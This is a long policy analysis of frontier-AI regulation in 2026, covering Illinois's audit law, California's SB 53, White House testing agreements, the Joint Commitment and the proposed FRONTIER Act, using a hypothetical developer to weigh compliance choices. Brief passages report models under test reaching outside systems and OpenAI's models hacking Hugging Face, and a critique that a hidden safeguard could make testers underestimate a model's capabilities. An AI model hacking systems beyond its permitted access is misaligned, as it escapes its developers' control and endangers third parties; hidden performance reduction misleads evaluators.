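Suppose Larkfield moves up the launch of its 2028 flagship model, and the outside specialists get nine days instead of the promised three weeks. The system card truthfully mentions outside biological testing, so a reader in California sees nothing wrong. The Illinois auditor compares the framework with the access logs and reports a deviation. If Larkfield receives the report on 1 November, it has until 1 December to publish it.

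Unless Larkfield redacts the finding, the attorneys general of California and New York can read it too. Large developers have nearly the same framework duties in all three states, so one Illinois audit could reveal violations in all three. But if Larkfield had promised only "appropriate" outside testing, the auditor might find no deviation.

Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Larkfield wouldn't have to publish the results of a voluntary audit in 2027 and could fix its problems before the first official audit. That would be a clear case of anticipatory compliance, but outsiders would learn of it only if Larkfield announced it.

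The Act allows a developer to comply by following a federal law instead, but only if Illinois officials find that the federal law requires equivalent outside audits. The parallel provisions in California's and New York's laws cover only safety incident reporting and set no such condition. An audit program built for Illinois would therefore probably remain useful if Congress passed a law that did not override the states' laws.

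### How disclosure could increase testing, or reduce it

The earlier rule for when to prepare can also account for the embarrassment of having no outside evaluators to report. In the first example of that rule, Larkfield prepared if it put the chance of a testing duty above one third. If being able to name an outside tester is worth $2 million in reputation, on top of the value of the results, the threshold falls to one ninth. If it is worth more than $3 million, Larkfield tests whether or not it expects a testing duty.

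For that to happen, somebody has to read the disclosures and care about them. Brookings expects transparency reports to become a normal requirement in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, which could also lead startups below the revenue threshold to adopt them. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

Private groups already compare developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. The index appeared in July, so Anthropic had made some commitment to audits before other developers made their promises in September. If that commitment is in the framework Anthropic publishes under SB 53, California law already requires the company to keep it.

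But a disclosure duty can also discourage testing. If Larkfield commissions an outside test as part of its framework, it must summarize the results, even if they are alarming. A company that fears what specialists would find might prefer to admit that it hired none. The duty to comply with one's own framework may have a similar effect, because Larkfield's lawyers will see much more legal risk in promising "three weeks" than in promising "appropriate external input." In the same index, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. If lawmakers penalize broken promises, companies will probably make fewer or vaguer ones.

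The duty may also have little effect on the leading labs because most of them were already naming outside testers. It would mainly put pressure on a developer that had nobody to name, and one brief engagement might be enough to relieve that pressure.

### Transparency reports in 2026

xAI published a model card for Grok 4.20 on 7 April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the passage on third-party assessment is two sentences long. The company writes that it gives outside evaluators an early version of the model, that they probe which requests it refuses, and that the testing covers various subjects "with a focus on catastrophic risk." The passage doesn't name the evaluators or state how long they had. A reader can't tell three days from three months, so it is debatable whether xAI has disclosed the "extent" of their involvement.

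More detail was available on GPT-5, which OpenAI released before any American state required such disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) names CAISI, the UK's AISI and Microsoft's red team as testers, along with the subjects each covered. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks. Some evaluators used versions without safety filters, or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A regulator could start with these items to define "extent" more precisely.

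Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, opens with the company's own conclusions that the model doesn't advance its capability frontier and poses "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models." These conclusions are candid, but a reader would also want to know whether anyone independent agrees. The state laws have no equivalent of the EU Code's exemption for models similar to or safer than earlier ones, so a large developer must make the same statement about outside evaluators for every new model above the computing threshold.

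In *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula in Norway argue that Anthropic overstated how far others could verify its claims. They also found that the company had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, which can inflate a model's scores if it has already seen the test questions. They objected to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Outside testers could underestimate what the model can do if such a safeguard were active during a test and nobody told them.

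The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A developer can publish less than it did the year before and still comply with SB 53, which requires summaries of risk assessments but only encourages disclosures that meet or exceed best practice.

### Disclosure without verification

ARI, the advocacy group that opposes SB 53 as a national standard, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, so the group expects it only in "fairly egregious cases." A breach like Larkfield's nine-day test would escape enforcement.

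That may be slightly too pessimistic. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and those employees would know that the specialists got nine days. But the state would then depend on one of them risking their career to report that the specialists got twelve days too few.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that the field is too young for the law to require much more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. On this view, SB 53 makes developers produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Tino Cuéllar, a co-author who now works at Anthropic, co-led the expert group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025),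 which proposed this approach. The Carnegie report is thus partly a defense of his own design, though it also concedes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation.

Two think tanks that generally favor light regulation reach similar conclusions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope but warns that the law's value depends on its execution and on updates to the definition of a frontier model.

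The argument that the science of testing is immature is convincing against a law that prescribes particular tests. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model could help build a weapon, and any method that legislators fixed in 2025 might already be obsolete. The argument is less convincing against an Illinois-style audit, because an auditor needs no new science to check whether specialists got the three weeks they were promised. Some promises are harder to check, such as a promise to make a serious effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, because judging that effort requires scarce expertise. California's deleted audit clause would have allowed until 2030 for that expertise to develop, while Illinois chose 2028.

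Lawmakers can also require verification and let the details change as the field develops. A bill in the New York State Senate would have the state's new AI office revise its rules for outside verifiers as the market for verification and the science of catastrophic risk change. Starting in 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must report annually on developments relevant to the Act and may recommend changes to it.

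Even a yearly audit would not fix a weak framework. In ARI's example, a developer writes in its framework that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. An auditor could then confirm that the developer had followed its framework.

California has begun to build up the supply of auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported in September that new laws create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for "independent verification organizations," which is also the FRONTIER Act's term for its licensed assessors. An expert at the AI Governance Lab told CIO Dive that this was a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits."

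## US federal testing before and after the 2023 executive order was revoked

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, while states were adding duties of their own. If expected federal duties had been driving outside testing, there should have been less of it after the revocation. Developers kept naming outside testers, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because the order had never given them much reason to use outside testers.

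### What the order required

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over private industry for national defense. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing or planning to develop a very powerful general-purpose model. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as gene sequences. By common estimates, training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had taken about a fifth of the general threshold, so the requirement applied mainly to future models.

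Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* says the 2023 order imposed "testing and reporting requirements," but the order didn't require any company to use outside testers. If Larkfield had trained Heron in 2024, it could have complied by having its own employees do all the red-teaming and sending Commerce the results. If it had also hired the biosecurity firm, the order would only have required it to report that firm's results too.

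In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would tell the bureau whether it had carried out a training run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau had tested the reporting in a pilot survey but never issued a final rule, so the quarterly requirement never took effect.

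### The agreements of August 2024

Federal testing of models began under separate agreements. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test their models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, says that the agreements gave NIST access to major new models "prior to and following their public release." The agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover other frontier developers.

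The executive order did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to sign a testing agreement. The more pressing legal threat that week was California's SB 1047, which passed the state legislature at almost the same time and was about to reach Governor Newsom. OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. Announcing the company's agreement, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level." OpenAI seems to have been offering voluntary federal testing as an alternative to a state law, though it may simply have valued the government's expertise. Anthropic was friendlier to the amended bill, so this motive fits Anthropic less well.

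The institute then worked with the UK's AISI to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both before the end of 2024.

### What happened after the revocation

The two agreements stayed in place after the revocation because they did not depend on the order. The institute lost its director in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". In July, the White House's AI action plan assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

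Developers continued to name outside testers after the order was revoked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, listed the American and British institutes among the model's pre-release testers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 did the same in August. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who in May 2026 described both companies' partnerships with CAISI as "ongoing." By then, the parties had renegotiated the terms to match the new administration's priorities.

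This counts against the idea that developers were testing mainly because they expected federal duties. It is weaker evidence about the effect of expected laws in general. A federal duty to use outside testers was unlikely both before and after January 2025, so the revocation could hardly have changed its probability much.

The revocation date is also an imprecise dividing line, because developers had good reason to expect the order to be revoked by the time OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. The Republican platform had promised in July to repeal it, and Trump won the election on 5 November. If the order had been the main reason for outside tests, companies might have started to cancel them that autumn.

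Other laws also make the result hard to interpret. The EU's duties for new models began to apply in August 2025. California's legislature worked on SB 53 for much of 2025, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in June. The law firm Pillsbury cites both states as examples of continued legislation while federal policy stayed voluntary. During 2025, a large developer probably became more likely to face *some* duty connected with outside testing, even as a federal duty became less likely. A company might also have continued because it had already paid to set up its first outside tests, or because it had promised independent testing in the July 2023 commitments, which Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) summarizes.

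Companies that had no federal testing agreement when the order was revoked are more informative. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI only in May 2026, more than fifteen months later. Until then, they had announced none, while the companies that already had agreements kept them. That is what we would expect if companies need some outside pressure to start testing but not to continue it. However, the three hadn't signed in the last months of the Biden administration either, and Google was already letting Britain's AISI and private firms test its models.

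### Executive pressure in 2026

The new agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before public release and to do related research. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Commerce announced the agreements one day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of AI, possibly including government clearance of new models before release.

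The timing suggests that the companies expected something stricter. But lawyers rarely conclude three such agreements overnight, so the negotiations must have begun before those reports, perhaps because the companies had heard about the plans privately. Safety concerns could also have led to both the agreements and the talk of clearance. SiliconANGLE says these concerns had been growing since Anthropic partially released a new model.

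Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had objected. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

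The 30-day period ends on the date the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners," which can be well before the public release. Suppose Larkfield wants a group of hospitals and power companies to have Heron from 10 November, a month before it goes on sale. A full 30-day review would have to start by 11 October. Larkfield could also refuse the review, because the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or clearance.

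It also moves the work toward the security agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency are in charge, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is one of the bodies consulted. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security. A review of this kind would not give developers outside evidence about manipulation or loss of control.

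### How voluntary was it?

In the summer of 2026, developers had reasons to cooperate that were not in the order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. De Mooy, a policy consultant, thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting the government would be worse for them than complying. In late June, the White House was also pressing Meta to join the voluntary reviews, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

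A developer caught unready would lose much more from a shutdown by the president than from a fine sought by a state attorney general. Larkfield earns about $5.5 million a day, so a nineteen-day shutdown would cost it about $104 million if it lost all its revenue. The loss would be smaller if it could keep selling older models or if customers had paid in advance, but even a tenth of that sum is about ten times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

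A developer can't know how much a voluntary test will protect it. Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the government for almost two years when it lost access to its own market. If cooperation doesn't reliably prevent a shutdown, the size of the threat is a weaker reason to cooperate than it seems.

This kind of pressure also differs from an expected law because it depends on an official's discretion. Companies have no bill text to prepare for, and the pressure can disappear when the official changes jobs. A company facing it would sensibly do whatever current officials asked, without investing much in anything permanent.

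### The framework nobody outside could read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The government classified the benchmarks and thresholds. It neither classified nor published the framework itself, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) adds that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies attended a meeting about it on 4 August.

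Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported complaints from companies outside the major players in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A company that has read the framework can estimate how much of its preparation will fit, but a smaller lab that hasn't read it may build the wrong thing or wait.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release and must keep some technical details secret. She objects that a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify, how long a review might last, or how to appeal. She compares the framework with export controls on encryption, for which the government published the thresholds, such as key lengths, and classified only its assessment methods. When she wrote, about 100 organizations had early access to reviewed models, and the government had not published its criteria for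 choosing those organizations. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework to be published so that Congress could use it in drafting a law.

BGR defends the voluntary framework as a workable place to start, even if people disagree about the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service is more doubtful, saying the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

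Secrecy also makes the effect of the June order hard to measure. De Mooy reports that within days of the signing, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If so, a drop in public reports after June 2026 would not mean that CAISI was testing less, and a developer could take part in every review without any public record of it.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

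On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained its first promise of outside audits. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document whose signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, were not among them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses another name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and describes its four layers:

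- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external "auditor or evaluator" that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The external check is closer to a compliance audit than to a pre-deployment evaluation, because it assesses the company's controls. But the word "evaluator" could also include a firm that tests models. If Larkfield had signed, it could perhaps have hired its biosecurity firm to try to defeat Heron's safeguards and counted that as the external check.

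The companies may have been preparing for a law, since the document says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A company that already expected to need an auditor in Illinois by 2028 gave up little by promising one in 2026.

The events of that summer offer another explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems, and under the document, companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. That clause matches the incidents much more closely than it matches any state law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from the same month in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and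 both the president and the companies needed to show that they were doing something.

Trump was also unlikely to impose binding rules. On the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Duball describes the Joint Commitment as a stopgap for federal legislation, which the president continued to oppose. The side offering the deal was not threatening to legislate, so a bargain of the kind Segerson and Miceli describe is less likely at the federal level. The companies might still have hoped that the Joint Commitment would weaken the case for a bill in Congress or for more state laws.

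Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised. The promise involving external auditors had the least precedent.

### The December deadlines

The Joint Commitment had no dates, but an administration task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, set deadlines after meeting the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said each company will also "aim to" have its board committee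 meet by the January deadline to review compliance.

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could spend January advising on the standards, but it would then be auditing its own advice. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor had done no work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

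Illinois settles several matters that the Joint Commitment leaves open.

| | Joint Commitment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls work | Whether the company follows its framework and reports truthfully |
| Who qualifies | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | An independent auditor with frontier-safety expertise who follows accepted auditing standards |
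| Who sees the result | The board committee | The state and the public, with redactions |
| Penalty for failing to comply | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when hacking incidents would become more serious as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

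Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, defended the attempt to balance regulation with freedom to innovate, including innovation in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges unanswered questions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said "this is a start" and that nobody meant it to be the last step.

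Trump defended self-policing by saying that outsiders find it "very hard" to get into such complex models. If that is true, the external auditors he had just asked the companies to hire would have the same difficulty.

The defenders have a fair point about speed, since the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Illinois gave developers about eighteen months after enactment. California can also enforce the promise if a company writes it into its SB 53 framework. But the critics are right that without a qualification standard or a completion date, hiring an auditor proves very little about how thorough the audit will be.

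The companies also have a reason to meet the first deadlines. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days run from that date, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline. A company that has an auditor and a working board committee by then will find it easier to argue that no new rule is needed.

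The contracts may show which motive mattered more. A company preparing for Illinois's requirements would choose an auditor that meets the state's conditions on independence and expertise, and have it examine the published framework. A company mainly responding to the White House could hire a consultant it already used, limit the work to the controls against unintended hacking, and let the contract end after the first report to the board.

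## How labs prepare while Congress decides whether to override state laws

A developer that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law has to guess whether that law will still bind it in 2028. Congress could override (or "preempt") it, along with similar laws in California and New York. Several attempts since 2025 have failed or stalled. The 2025 proposals would have removed state duties without replacing them, but those made since June 2026 would add federal duties, some stricter than the states'.

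### The attempts so far

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, but *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that this attempt also failed.

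President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal any of those laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Federal agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with power Congress has given them.

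The White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

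On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could override all three state frontier laws. In exchange, the draft offered a federal system of outside verification. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LawAI, a research institute, called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger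 federal powers.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, he also wanted the bill to include new language on containing models, according to Kelley's (2026) *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The bill is still a proposal.

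Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of some models. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

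Two House announcements followed on 19 November. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined a rival, the SAFE AI Act, which would let states adopt stronger protections. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling," and her Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy, says it brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors were still drafting the text.

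Any of these bills that hasn't passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. After the November elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. A bill that overrides state laws will now need Democratic votes, while one that leaves them alone will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Democrats could accept some preemption in return for a strict federal audit. If the two sides don't agree, the Illinois audit goes ahead in 2028.

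### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The July text of the U.S. House bill sorts developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
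| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. Suppose a developer called Larkfield has had $2 billion in revenue in each of the last three years and spent $9 billion on AI over that period. Its revenue is high enough for the top tier but its spending isn't, so it would need a compliance auditor but not an IVO. After spending another $1 billion, it would need both.

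The federal audit requirement would also cover some companies that Illinois law does not. A startup with $20 million in yearly revenue is far below the $500 million threshold in the state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to have an audit if it spent $1 billion on AI over three years. A startup with almost no revenue would not need an audit, but would have to publish reports on its models.

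### The yearly audit and the IVO

The federal compliance audit would closely resemble the one in Illinois, including the ban on making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The federal auditor would check only whether the developer follows its framework, whereas the Illinois auditor also checks the developer's public reports. But the federal auditor would have an explicit right of access to staff and systems. The framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so a developer couldn't pass by following a framework that contained no commitments.

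The penalties are much heavier too. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If Larkfield hired its auditor 60 days late, it could owe $60 million, as much as its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act.

An IVO would judge a developer's framework, governance and safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard leaves a lot to judgment. Suppose Heron speeds up drug discovery but also gives novices some help with a dangerous pathogen. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Heron passes.

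At least every six months, the IVO would report its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though the department's rules could. If the IVO thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

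An organization applying for a license would submit its proposed tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and a plan for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Because developers would pay the IVOs, the rules would have to define independence in a way that allows some industry income.

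An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give IVOs a reason to examine models carefully, but also to recommend more precautions than they think necessary. Because the bill largely protects them from lawsuits, they would have more reason to worry about losing their license than about paying damages.

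*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compares the similar scheme in the June draft with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which company managers design financial controls and auditors check both the design and whether the controls work. It warns that such reviews tend to become box-ticking unless the standard sets a minimum. The July bill's minimum requirements for frameworks could do this if the Under Secretary makes them demanding enough.

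Developers would not need an IVO's approval before releasing a model. A very large developer would have to retain an IVO within a year after the first IVO with capacity to take on work received its license. A company that reached the top tier later would have at least 90 days. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and applicants would then need time to qualify. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027 and the first such IVO got its license that December, developers already in the top tier would have until December 2028 to retain one.

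### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, and could request a hearing within ten days of receiving it. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison.

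These orders might protect developers, even though they look alarming. The bill would make them the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer avoid a hearing by using export controls for that purpose, though it could still give a different reason, such as espionage. After the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in 2026, a developer might accept a yearly audit in return for a fixed procedure and a chance to contest an order.

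### Which state laws would go

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all of them limited to catastrophic risk:

- disclosure of a developer's safety practices, test results and models
- audits and other assessments by outsiders, including any duty to give them access
- reports of safety incidents to a state

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. The bill's text names no state law and doesn't define "new." A state could argue that its older duties survive because they aren't new. That argument seems weak, since the bill also bars states from *enforcing* such duties, but a court would have to settle it.

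The bill expressly spares state laws of general application, laws that protect minors, and rules on what state governments buy. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they concern what employees report rather than what the developer discloses. According to Trahan's office, the June draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers summarize their training data. The July bill would probably not override that law unless the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk.

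Read literally, the clause might also leave states free to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, because such a ban would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report. That would be an odd result for a bill meant to give developers uniform rules.

The July bill covers a narrower subject than the June draft but has no three-year limit, so Congress would have to pass another law to restore the states' powers. The ban on state enforcement would start on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, Larkfield could stop following the framework it had published under California law and have no comparable federal duty until March 2028. Under that timeline, the federal audit duty would also start two months later than the one in Illinois.

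### Preparations that keep their value

Suppose Larkfield estimates a 30 percent chance that the Illinois audit requirement survives, a 50 percent chance that a federal law replaces it with its own audit requirement, and a 20 percent chance that no audit requirement survives. In the first example of the earlier rule for when to prepare, work was worth doing now if the chance of needing it was above one third. Work that would be useful for either audit passes that threshold, with an 80 percent chance of being needed, but work that would be useful only for the Illinois audit does not.

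The table sorts typical preparations by what Congress might do.

| Preparation | State laws stand | FRONTIER Act replaces them | Federal floor, states may go further | State laws fall, nothing replaces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated records of tests and sign-offs | Needed | Needed | Needed | Useful in lawsuits and in Europe |
| Procedures for outsiders' access | Needed | Needed, with wider access | Needed | Useful for voluntary tests |
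| Compliance auditor | Needed from 2028 | Needed within a year | Needed for Illinois | Useful for the White House promise |
| Contract with a future IVO | Wasted | Risky before licensing | Probably wasted | Wasted |
| Filing systems for particular states | Needed | Mostly wasted | Needed | Wasted |

Record-keeping is the safest way to prepare. Larkfield should log which version of Heron each outside team tested, for how many days, and who approved the release, because any of the proposed auditors would want to see those records.

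Access procedures need more thought. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let a developer require its compliance auditor to read documents on the premises without taking notes. The federal bill would require restrictions on an IVO to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, which might rule out a blanket ban on notes. The IVO would also have to report any serious limits on its access. Larkfield would do better to build a secure room where assessors can keep notes, even if it bans note-taking at first.

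A contract with a compliance auditor should last one year and cover everything either law requires. The auditor should therefore check the public reports as well as the framework, and conduct interviews as well as review documents. A clause allowing changes if Congress acts would have little downside. Signing a five-year deal with a firm that hopes to become an IVO would be a mistake, because nobody knows the licensing rules yet, and a firm that depends heavily on developers for income might not qualify.

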